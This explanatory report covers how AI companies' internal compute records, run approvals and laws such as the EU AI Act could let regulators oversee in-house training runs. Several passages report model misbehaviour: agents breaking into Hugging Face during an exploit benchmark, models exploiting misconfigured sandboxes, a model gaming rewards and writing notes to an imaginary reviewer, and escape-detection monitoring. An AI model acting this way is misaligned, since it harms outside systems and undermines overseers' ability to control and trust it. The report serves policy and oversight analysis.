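A regulator would benefit mainly because the company would commit in advance to claims about a particular run. If the company wrote that a training environment had no internet access, an inspector could check this against the network records. The inspector would also have a dated document naming the run, which job logs usually don't provide.

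The company would still choose the evidence, and it might write a persuasive case for a run it had already decided to continue. The case could also become outdated, because a team may add tasks, adjust the rewards or move to another cluster during the run. Staff would need to update the case and record which jobs or checkpoints each version covered.

### How Anthropic approves the parts of a run

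Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is mainly about approving what goes into a run. In reinforcement learning, a model practices in environments, each consisting of tasks and software that scores its attempts. A run uses a mix of environments, so Anthropic can remove one and continue the rest of the training.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks while staff built software to detect escape attempts. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until the software improved.

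Anthropic had made a more thorough change in April, before those incidents. Its teams were producing environments faster than anyone could check them, and many had faults that let a model earn rewards by cheating. So for about a month, the company froze all changes to the environments used in its main training. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before its use in another training run.

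This is the clearest example in the published accounts of an approval required before training. But the approval covers an environment, and the company could use the same certified environment in a small experiment or in its largest run ever. A regulator would need the certificates and a list of the environments used in each run.

Anthropic also reports undoing part of a training run. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards and writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during reinforcement learning. Staff discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Three days on the invented cluster come to about 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who traced the finished model back through its checkpoints would miss the discarded training, which contains the best evidence that something had gone wrong.

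### Approved chips, unapproved work

A job can have a valid quota and run on the right machines while doing something nobody authorized. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. A job log like Microsoft's or Google's could have been correct in every field and still contained nothing about the break-in, because such logs don't record what a model does with the chips.

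Anthropic found smaller problems by running automated monitors over transcripts, the step-by-step records of what its models had written and done in internal tests. In several cases, staff had misconfigured a sandbox and a model had exploited the mistake, without compromising any outside system. Until the summer, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over.

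It also discovered that in a fraction of its training runs, rewards had depended partly on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The company tries hard to avoid this kind of training, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Engineers traced the problem to mistakes in the configuration of the software behind the training environments. The runs could have had every budget approval the company required, and their chip-hours would have looked the same without the mistakes.

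These examples involve models and faulty settings. An employee who secretly trained a model would be easier to catch with ordinary compute records, because the job would need a quota and would appear under someone's name. An inspector would need transcripts, configurations and network records to find a model misusing an approved job. Integrated companies keep some of these. Amazon, for example, says it logs network traffic and address lookups in the cloud accounts it uses to develop frontier models.

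### Stopping a run on rented and owned chips

An integrated company could copy most of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Reviewing workloads one at a time, certifying environments and going back to an earlier checkpoint all depend on software and staff, not on who owns the data center. Google and Microsoft may find these steps easier, because they also control the scheduler and the network. Microsoft explains how it protects its models from theft by pointing out that it operates the infrastructure on which it trains them. The same control would let it refuse to start a large job without a safety approval, but it doesn't describe such a check.

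If Google halted one of its own large runs on its own chips, it would hold both the developer's and the cloud provider's records, so a regulator couldn't check its account against a second company's. When a customer of a separate cloud provider halts a large run, the provider may see power use and network traffic drop, even if it doesn't know why. A regulator could compare those readings with the customer's account, but they would be weak evidence because the customer can put the chips to other work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during OpenAI's pause.

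Pausing a run also costs an owner and a tenant different amounts. A two-week pause on the invented cluster would idle 33.6 million chip-hours, worth about $50 million at the internal rate and $101 million at the market price. A tenant with a fixed contract pays whether it trains or not. During a shortage, an integrated company could offer some of the idle chips to cloud customers, as Microsoft did when it moved capacity to Azure and sold it within the quarter. That option should make the company more willing to stop a run, though it may also be less eager to restart one if customers are using the chips.

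This flexibility makes a safety pause harder to recognize afterwards. If a research team's usage falls and cloud sales rise, the company may have stopped a dangerous run or found a better-paying use for the chips. The research pause that Dai remembered and Amazon's retreat from its Nova models were both decisions about resources. Usage figures would look much the same in all these cases, so a regulator would need the company to have recorded its reason at the time.

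The integrated companies have disclosed little that is comparable to OpenAI's disclosures. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central oversight process before release. Pichai didn't mention a safety review when he announced the Gemini 4 run to investors, though Google may well have held one. Google could also have paused runs without announcing it. Outsiders know about Anthropic's three lost days in February only because Anthropic described them in August.

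### Approving the money and approving the risk

The evidence for budget approval is much stronger. Meta's capacity plans, Pichai's weekly reviews and Project Greenland's ranking rules all show senior people deciding who gets chips, mostly based on the return the company expects. A company can't avoid this step, because others also want the chips that a large run needs.

Safety approval usually comes later and depends on different evidence, such as a test result or a fault in a training environment. The budget holder and the safety reviewer may be different people who use different software. If the budget system lists a run by cost code and the safety team lists it by model name, an investigator would have to match the records by hand.

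A company could link job scheduling to safety approval with one extra field. Meta's engineers already have to choose a budget when they submit a job. The scheduler could also require a safety approval number for any job on more than, say, 10,000 chips, and reject jobs without one. Reviewers could base approval of a reinforcement learning run on tests of the starting model. Approval of a pre-training run would mean less, because reviewers would have to rely on forecasts and the security of the cluster.

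Even a complete set of approvals would be reliable only if people gave them carefully. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In an approval log, those environments would have looked the same as sound ones.

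## What laws let regulators demand about in-house computing

Companies create approvals, ledgers and job logs for their own purposes, so a regulator sees them only if the company volunteers them or a law requires it. The European Union's rules go furthest and cover many in-house training runs, but the main thing a company has to send is an estimate of the FLOP and an explanation of how it calculated it. The United States nearly began collecting quarterly reports on planned runs, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. California and New York use FLOP to decide which developers they regulate, but don't require them to report it.

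The table compares the provisions on four points that would matter to an investigator. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises large AI models.

| Provision and status | Does it cover in-house runs? | Number or underlying records? | Before or after training? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of large models, in force since August 2025 | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | A FLOP estimate and the method | Before or during, if the company can foresee crossing 10^25 | AI Office |
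| EU technical documentation, in force since August 2025 | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | FLOP, training time and energy | By release, with later updates | AI Office, on request |
| EU information requests, available since August 2026 | Yes, if the model is meant for the EU market | Potentially the records | Either | AI Office |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Yes | Reports on runs and clusters | Before and during | Commerce Department |
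| US proposal for quarterly reports, September 2024, not final when the order fell | Yes | Notices, then answers to questions | Up to six months before | Commerce Department |
| US customer-identification proposal, January 2024, not final when the order fell | No, only foreign customers | Customer identity and reports of training | Identity checks before, reports on training | Cloud provider, then Commerce Department |
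| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Neither | At release, plus regular summaries of risks from internal use | State attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Neither | Mostly at release and after incidents | State attorney general can sue |

### Europe's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The threshold is a tenth of the American one. The hypothetical 30-day run uses about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would pass the EU threshold on its third day.

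The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted phrase is meant to stop a company from starting the two weeks only when it crosses the threshold. In the hypothetical run, that company could report on day 17, with more than half of the computing done. Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can tell before they finish whether a model will meet the threshold.

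Recital 112 therefore relies on every large developer having an internal compute record, something like Meta's capacity contracts or the figures that Pichai reviews each week. This is a safe assumption, because no one gets 100,000 chips unless someone allocates them. But the company has to send only the number it calculated from the allocation and can keep the allocation record to itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a procedure for applying the recital. A company should estimate the model's total computing before it starts the main pre-training run. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the company notifies the Commission. If it doesn't, the company should closely monitor its actual and expected use during training and any later development, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises to that threshold.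 The notice should give the amount to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the company estimated it, including any approximations.

The estimate comes earlier than any fixed safety review in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Amazon. But Article 52 gives the Commission no veto, and a company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it trains. A company that made its estimate the day before the invented run started could take the full two weeks to report, when the run would be nearly half done, although it would have to explain how that was "without delay".

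A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to prove this. The guidelines strongly advise such a company to include the number of parameters and training examples. The AI Office could then check the company's FLOP figure using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A company that accepts the classification doesn't need to include these figures in its notice.

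If a company says nothing, the Commission can itself classify the model as one with systemic risk and fine the company. The Commission must also publish a list of such models, while protecting trade secrets. It says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What goes into the number

The guidelines allow a company to calculate FLOP from its hardware, with the formula used for the invented run. If the number of chips changes, the company calculates each period separately and adds the results. A company could total the invented run's 40 log entries this way, as long as someone knew that all 40 belonged to one model. Every operation counts equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

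In general, the company should count all computing that contributed to the model's abilities, including some work that a scheduler wouldn't label as training. If a model generates 100 pieces of private training text and the team keeps the best ten, the company has to count the computing for all 100. Nadella said that Microsoft's superintelligence team would use its Maia 200 chips partly to generate such text. Those jobs would look like inference in a log, so an auditor who added up only training jobs would miss them.

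The company must also count the training behind any models it merges. For MAI-Thinking-1, that includes the three specialists and their common base, which Microsoft would presumably count once. A company can leave out tests of the finished model, exploratory experiments that only informed the researchers, and separate models trained to score answers. So Microsoft needn't count the smaller models it trained to compare designs. Calculations that the chips repeat to save memory don't count either, so a company can't simply use the total computation its chips performed.

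The guidelines are less clear about abandoned training. The three failed jobs in the invented run contributed nothing to the finished model, so the general rule suggests leaving them out. But the guidelines also say to include any computing that directly contributed to updates of the model's parameters, and these jobs did update them before the team threw the results away. The answer makes no practical difference in Europe for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could determine whether the company has to notify anyone about a run close to 10^25.

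MAI-Thinking-1 is close to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for its base model, which is 3 × 10^24 below. The compute used for reinforcement learning, the specialist models and generating any private synthetic text would also count towards the threshold, but Microsoft hasn't published enough to calculate it.

The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Some allowance is unavoidable because nobody knows a run's utilization before it starts. But a company could estimate 7.8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just over 10^25. The company has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty, and that document would probably be more useful to an investigator than the estimate. If the company assumed 60 days on 10,000 chips, for example, the job logs should roughly match.

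A legal threshold can also lead companies to start keeping compute totals. Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Microsoft uses the same threshold and fallback to decide when to test fine-tuned models, so it very likely took them from the guidelines.

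The provider must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, separate from the notice. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires this to include the computing used for training, such as the number of FLOP, the training time, "other relevant details" and the known or estimated energy consumption. The section on design, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also requires the main design choices and the reasons for them. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, far longer than engineers need job logs.

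The energy figure is a useful check on the declared FLOP only if it comes from a meter. The invented run would use about 72 million kilowatt-hours at one kilowatt per chip, so a meter reading of half that would raise questions about the declared FLOP. But a company that doesn't know the energy consumption may base it on the computing used, and the two figures will then agree even if both are wrong.

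Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, the deadline is 2 August 2027.

### Models that stay inside the company

These duties fall on the developer, so they apply even if a run has no outside customer and the chips are outside Europe. If Google trains a new Gemini model in the United States and intends to sell it in Europe, it has to notify the Commission.

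The law is much less clear about a model that Google never intends to release. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. When the guidelines discuss notice for models still being planned or trained, they refer to models that a company intends to place on the market.

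Under the guidelines, a model that a company runs only in-house still counts as placed on the market if products or services for outside customers depend on it, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that ranked search results for European users would probably qualify. A model that only helped Google's researchers develop other models might not, even though Google DeepMind's policy classifies the automation of AI research as a high-risk internal deployment.

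Distillation widens this gap. A company trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", and the guidelines let it leave the parent's training out of the student's total. Suppose Google trained a parent with 10^26 FLOP, kept it in-house, and released a student that took 5 × 10^24. The student would be under the threshold. Google would have to report the parent only if distilling it counted as one of those internal uses, and the guidelines don't specify whether it does. The parent would have taken 20 times as much computing to train and would quite possibly be more dangerous.

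A company may also begin training a model before deciding what it is for. An investigator would learn more about its leaders' intentions from a capacity plan like Meta's than from job logs.

### Asking for the records behind the number

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power to request a provider's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether it complies with the Act. If the AI Office doubted a FLOP estimate, job logs, quota grants and records of internal charges would plausibly count as necessary information. No court has yet decided how far this power extends to a company's scheduling and accounting records.

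A request must state its purpose and specify the information the office wants, so officials need some idea of what a company's systems contain before they write one. They would do better to ask for every job that used more than 10,000 chips in a given period than for "training records". A request also works only if the company has kept the data, and these provisions require companies to document a model's training but not to keep every job log.

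A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, fines under these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google or Microsoft, 3% would be far more than the $108 million cost of the invented run.

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. In the year before that, it had talked to providers informally, and its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls such dialogues its "first tool of choice". It sent its first formal requests later in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.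 Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests, after speaking to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, and noted that they followed several security incidents at large AI laboratories.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and about copyright. Mondaq mentions no question about training compute. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission hadn't named them, and receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

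The Commission can also demand access to a model so that it or its experts can evaluate it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this may involve source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials may also require the company to turn off logging of what they do, to protect the integrity of the test. The regulation's list doesn't mention the cluster that trained the model or the scheduler's records, so an official who wanted those would have a stronger legal basis with an information request.

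In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market but doesn't mention halting a training run.

It is unclear whether the AI Office could make much use of a large set of job logs. Of its 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by companies, and that none had an independent technical means of checking those figures or finding undisclosed runs. The Commission is aware of this problem, since a report from its research centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines how officials might verify both declared and undeclared runs.

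### The American reports that stopped

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, whether they rented their chips or owned them. It therefore covered Google's own runs in the same way as a start-up's.

Companies also had to report large clusters, including their locations and computing power. Ansari gives the threshold as more than 10^20 operations per second, combined with fast networking. The invented cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, so its total peak is exactly 10^20.

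The cluster reports would have helped with compute accounting because they covered capacity regardless of how the company used it. An official could have compared a company's declared runs with its clusters and asked what the remaining chips were used for. The European notice covers one model at a time and omits the company's total capacity.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have declared any training run above 10^26 operations, and any large cluster, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department could then have sent questions about topics such as security, control of the model's weights and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If Google had planned the invented run five months ahead, officials would have known about it well before it started. The proposal would have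 required companies to submit notices and answers, but not their job logs.

Commerce hadn't finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report training runs and clusters. Ansari argues that the order showed that such reporting was practical, but concedes that nobody had tested how accurate or complete the reports would be if companies tried to evade the requirement. The claim that reporting was practical seems too strong, because the quarterly reports never began.

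A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. As Heim and colleagues explain, the government also wanted providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. An American company training on its own chips would have had no foreign customer to report. DeepMind Technologies is a British company, so it might have counted as a foreign customer if it rented chips from Google's cloud business, but its accounts don't show that it does.

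### State laws, Britain and China

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one and intend to use that much. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer must estimate this total to know whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to send the estimate to anyone. If a company decided it was just under the threshold, the state would have no filing to question.

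The law does deal with models that stay in-house. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A model that Google kept for its researchers could come under this rule even if it fell outside the European one. The summary covers what the model might do, but needn't identify the computing jobs or cluster that produced the model.

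SB 53's record-keeping rule covers only trade secrets and other sensitive details that a developer removes from a safety document before publishing it. The developer must keep that information for five years. Job logs aren't safety documents, so the rule doesn't stop developers from deleting them. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of their safety work or their computing. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

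New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and, after amendments, much of the same approach. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours. An incident could prompt the state to ask how a company trained the model involved, but the logs might be gone by then.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, relies on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, as Ansari notes, and can't compel them to take part. China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public, so Alibaba or ByteDance could train a model for purely internal use without being covered.

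## The argument over treating internal records like customer records

None of these laws treats a company's own laboratory as a customer of its cloud business. Heim and colleagues think oversight through providers should cover such laboratories too, and they chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud provider" partly to include companies that mostly supply their own computing power. But they concede that their scheme is weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company.

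### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to protect models from theft and keep general records of who uses their chips and how much. Providers would normally hand over these records only when the law required it. They would also check what customers told them, such as whether a job was training a model and how large it was, and slow down or cut off customers who broke the rules.

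A cloud provider's security and record keeping carry over to in-house training fairly well, but its verification and enforcement don't. Suppose a start-up wants to rent the 100,000 chips for the invented 30-day run. The provider withholds the chips unless the start-up proves that it has notified the government. If the run goes ahead, the provider guards the building and logs 72 million chip-hours. If Google's own laboratory trains the same model on Google's chips, Google can still guard the building and log the hours, but it would have to check its own proof of notification and, if that were missing, withhold the chips from its own laboratory.

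Heim and colleagues describe two methods of compute accounting for checking the size of a run. The theoretical method applies the usual FLOP formula with an assumed utilization, so it needs little more than billing data. The empirical method uses machine readings, such as the number of instructions each chip has executed, its memory traffic, and its power draw. Even the empirical method gives only an upper limit for a particular model, because some operations may have served another purpose. A cloud provider would have to explain in its terms of service how it collects and uses these readings. A company that measures its own jobs has no customer to ask, so it can more easily use the empirical method, which is more precise.

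*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a way for providers to identify their customers. When a customer sought enough computing power for a frontier model, the provider would establish who owned and controlled the company and ask in general terms what the chips were for. It would then watch for changes in use and keep records of what it had supplied or refused. Egan and Heim were more tentative about in-house training, writing that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies to monitor and record their own use too. They wanted more research on this and thought the government would probably need new legal authority.

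One legal difficulty is deciding what event should trigger the duty. In its proposal on foreign customers, the Department of Commerce (2024) chose a trigger that applies when a customer "transacts with" a provider. In-house runs involve no such transaction, so a rule covering them would need a different trigger, perhaps a company's allocation of more than 10,000 chips to one project.

### The two kinds of record compared

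| Function | Customer record | Internal compute record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A legal entity, though a shell company can hide its owner | A known company, but perhaps only an engineer's or team's name |
| Quantity | Chips and hours, sometimes utilization | Chips and hours, often with utilization or an estimate of FLOP |
| Purpose | At most, the customer's own statement | Plans, code and settings, spread over several systems |
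| Timing | From the order or contract | Sometimes from a capacity plan made months or years ahead |
| Retention | Invoices last for years because of tax rules | Charges may last as long, but job logs often have no published minimum |
| Independence | Buyer and seller each keep a copy | One company writes every copy |
| Power to refuse service | The provider can cut off the customer | The company would have to stop itself |

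Internal and customer records differ less on identity than they seem to. Egan and Heim's checklist includes directors, beneficial owners and proof of incorporation because a dangerous customer might hide behind a shell company. Google DeepMind's owner is already known, but an investigator would want to know which executive requested the chips and who approved the request, so an in-house version of the form would have to include those names.

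Internal records are much better than customer records at showing what computing power is used for. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from technology trade groups about the proposal on foreign customers, said providers don't readily have access to information about how their customers train AI. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies doing business with China, thought customers were very unlikely to hand over such confidential details. It also pointed out that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, generally forbids providers to disclose customer records without legal process.

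A provider can try to infer a job's purpose from the machines running it instead. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model a job was running. They doubt the accuracy would be as high in a commercial data center, and note that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error might lead to a false report to a regulator.

These obstacles largely disappear when a company trains its own model, and the harder task is collecting the information. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that a company would have to coordinate its lawyers with the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customers' needs. The Chamber was arguing against frequent reports, but its list is also a useful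 guide to where an investigator should look.

Internal records can also give earlier warning. Egan and Heim say customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so a provider learns about a big order before it supplies the chips. When a customer's total needs are unclear, they suggest alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the invented run would set off those alerts on days 15 and 24 and cross the threshold on day 29. Meta plans its capacity much further ahead, but those plans are less firm because a company can change its own plan without breaking a contract.

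Customer records and internal records have different weaknesses as measures of how much computing a training run used. A customer can split a run among several providers, each of which sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier, since a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, and a developer might need more than ten suitable providers to keep each share below the threshold. A company that trains only on its own chips can see the whole run in its top-level scheduler, but its engineers choose what to count, whereas chip-hours on an invoice mean much the same thing everywhere. SIIA, an American software trade association, warned in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that companies calculate training compute in different ways, and asked the government to follow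 the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### What a counterparty adds

If the start-up rents its chips at the invented market price of $3 an hour, it owes the provider $216 million. If the meter is off by 10%, either the start-up overpays or the provider is underpaid by almost $22 million. Each company keeps its own accounts, and the payment also appears in a bank's records. To remove the run from the books, both companies would have to alter their records and find another explanation for the payment.

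For in-house work charged at the internal rate of $1.50, the same error only moves about $11 million from one budget to another. The finance department's charge is a partial second record, but the same company produces both that charge and the scheduler's log.

However, the counterparty check covers less than this example suggests. The buyer and seller have opposed interests in the bill, so they check only what affects it. If the start-up reserves 100,000 chips for a fixed price, neither side has a financial reason to dispute how it used them. The contract is then good evidence of the most computing the start-up could have done, but poor evidence of what it did. Even with metered billing, the seller has no reason to check what the computing was for.

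Buyers and sellers can also share interests. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude" when a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, since both profit from rapid progress. Their examples of such partners are Amazon with Anthropic and Microsoft with OpenAI. Microsoft would also risk a great deal by cutting off OpenAI, because OpenAI has accounted for so much of its contracted business. An invoice to an unrelated start-up is therefore better evidence than an invoice between partners, which may be only somewhat more independent than an internal charge.

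### Extending providers' duties to their own laboratories

The best argument for covering in-house training is that a model is equally dangerous whether its developer rents the chips or owns them. A rule for rented chips alone would also give companies a reason to own them. A start-up that rents chips would have to prove its identity and wait for approval, while a competitor with its own data centers could begin at once. Heim and colleagues worry that regulation could strengthen the largest cloud companies, because smaller firms find it harder to bear the costs. Exempting those companies' own laboratories would make the problem worse.

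A critic could reply that having Google verify itself is a formality. Heim and colleagues partly agree, and call for more outside scrutiny when the provider and developer are the same firm. They suggest inspections, whistleblower protections, and rules to keep the two sides of the business sufficiently independent. They also note that many industries limit how a platform's owner may do business on it, and that regulators could license compute providers as they license operators of other critical infrastructure.

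A regulator might require Google DeepMind to request large amounts of capacity from Google's cloud business on written terms. The request would name the person responsible, the project, the number of chips and the dates. It would fill several gaps in the job logs and give an investigator one document to start from. The cloud business still wouldn't be a real counterparty, because Pichai is in charge of both sides and reviews chip allocation himself.

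The power to refuse service is even harder to reproduce. A cloud provider can disconnect a customer within minutes, but a manager at Google's cloud business who tried to disconnect Google DeepMind could presumably be overruled the same day. Heim and colleagues suggest making a company's operating license or its access to the newest chips depend on compliance. That would give a regulator real influence over future plans, but losing next year's chips wouldn't stop a run on chips already installed. For that, the regulator would need the power to order the company to halt the run.

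### Relying on duties placed on developers

A simpler approach is to regulate these companies as developers. Know-your-customer rules help a government discover who is training large models, but it already knows that Google, Microsoft and Amazon do, so it could ask them directly. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an American advocacy group, supported direct reporting by developers and urged Congress to authorize it explicitly. Europe's AI Act also puts its duties on the developer. If the same company also had to report as its own provider, it could end up reporting the same number twice. SIIA was already worried that companies in several countries would have to report the same things repeatedly.

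But a government can know who the company is without knowing what it is training now. Heim and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to rules for developers, and want providers' data partly to check what developers report. This argument is strong for rented chips, because the data comes from another company. When a company trains on its own chips, a second report would be useful only if a different department prepared it from different records, for example if finance calculated chip-hours from its charges while the laboratory calculated FLOP from its models.

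The redundancy objection is therefore mostly right about a second report, but the underlying records are still needed. A rule could require developers to keep the job logs of large runs for five years, record which checkpoints each job loaded and saved, and name the person who approved the capacity. For in-house training, that would achieve most of what provider duties could, without treating a laboratory as its own customer.

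Some experts wanted to move more slowly even with customer rules. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from Georgetown University's CSET, advised the American government to begin by identifying customers and to delay monitoring their AI training until allied countries had complementary rules. One reason to coordinate, according to Egan and Heim, is that customers who dislike American rules can move to a foreign provider. This is less of a concern with in-house training. Google, for example, can't easily leave its own data centers. It could run a job at one of its foreign sites, but a rule that applied to the company wherever it trained would cover those sites too.

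### Distrusting what a company writes about itself

Internal records can be unreliable because the company may have kept them badly or changed them. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for a confidential channel through which AI workers could report to the government, and for a registry to track large collections of chips. Both would give officials information that the company's managers hadn't prepared for them. An official could use the registry to ask about a cluster missing from the company's reports, and might hear from a worker about a run missing from the logs.

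Employees could partly replace the missing counterparty. A researcher notices when her project loses its chips for three months, just as a customer notices when a provider bills it for chips it never received. But she might not know what the chips were used for instead, and people who report their employers risk their careers. Egan and Heim suggest financial rewards for workers who report violations.

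One argument for trusting internal records is that companies depend on them, so a company that falsified them would make its own work harder. It would probably need one set of records for its staff and another for the regulator, and the people maintaining them might reveal the deception.

This defense works better against false entries than against missing ones. A company can leave out a whole cluster, delete old logs on schedule or stop recording a field without writing anything untrue. An honest company might do the same to save storage. A regulator that accepted internal records would therefore have to specify what they must contain and how long the company must keep them, and would need a way to confirm that nothing was missing.

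### What companies fear from disclosure

Company and industry groups have mainly objected to the cost of reporting and to what might happen to the information afterwards. SIIA, the Chamber and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) commented on the proposal for quarterly reports about large runs and clusters. All three wanted fewer reports, secure storage and protection from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held data. It also objected to companies emailing an encrypted file and its password in separate messages, since an intruder in the inbox could read both.

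None of the three discusses giving regulators access to job logs, which could be more sensitive than the proposed reports. Google's quota approvals might show rivals when the next Gemini is due, how much computing it will use and which ideas the company has dropped. Logs that identify particular machines could help a thief decide where to look for a model's weights. A complete account of a company's chips would also show how many its cloud customers use in total. An official who saw such figures for Microsoft before investors did could profit by trading its shares.

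These are good reasons to control who sees the records and where the copies go, but not to let companies delete the originals. CCIA acknowledged that the proposed reports would already count as confidential business information under the Defense Production Act. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them, and the same distinction could apply to internal records. The company would store the logs, and an inspector with a specific question would read the relevant ones on its premises. Limiting requests to jobs on more than 10,000 chips would also partly meet SIIA's demand that officials collect only narrowly tailored information.

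The objection based on cost is weaker, at least for companies of this size. The government estimated 5,000 hours of work a year among up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. The trade groups thought this was far too low. But even if the true figure were ten times higher and each hour cost $200, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, less than 1% of the $108 million internal cost of the hypothetical training run. The expense would be a greater burden for a smaller developer.

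Fewer reports would also make it easier to miss a run. If companies declared their plans for the next six months only once a year, in January, a run that Google planned in August and finished in October might not appear until the following January. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions, twice the proposed limit and twice the length of the hypothetical run. It also suggested letting a company that had already reported a cluster confirm that nothing had changed, which would save work without losing information.

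The cloud companies made related objections to the proposal on foreign customers. Egan and Heim describe Microsoft as an early supporter of know-your-customer checks for AI. But Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company later asked the government to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposal. Microsoft could consistently support customer checks and want them to collect less data. Friedman adds in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that Amazon Web Services raised security issues and that the government received nearly 500 comments. A company that supports checks on customers may still be unwilling to open its own research to inspection.

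### How far the comparison with banks holds

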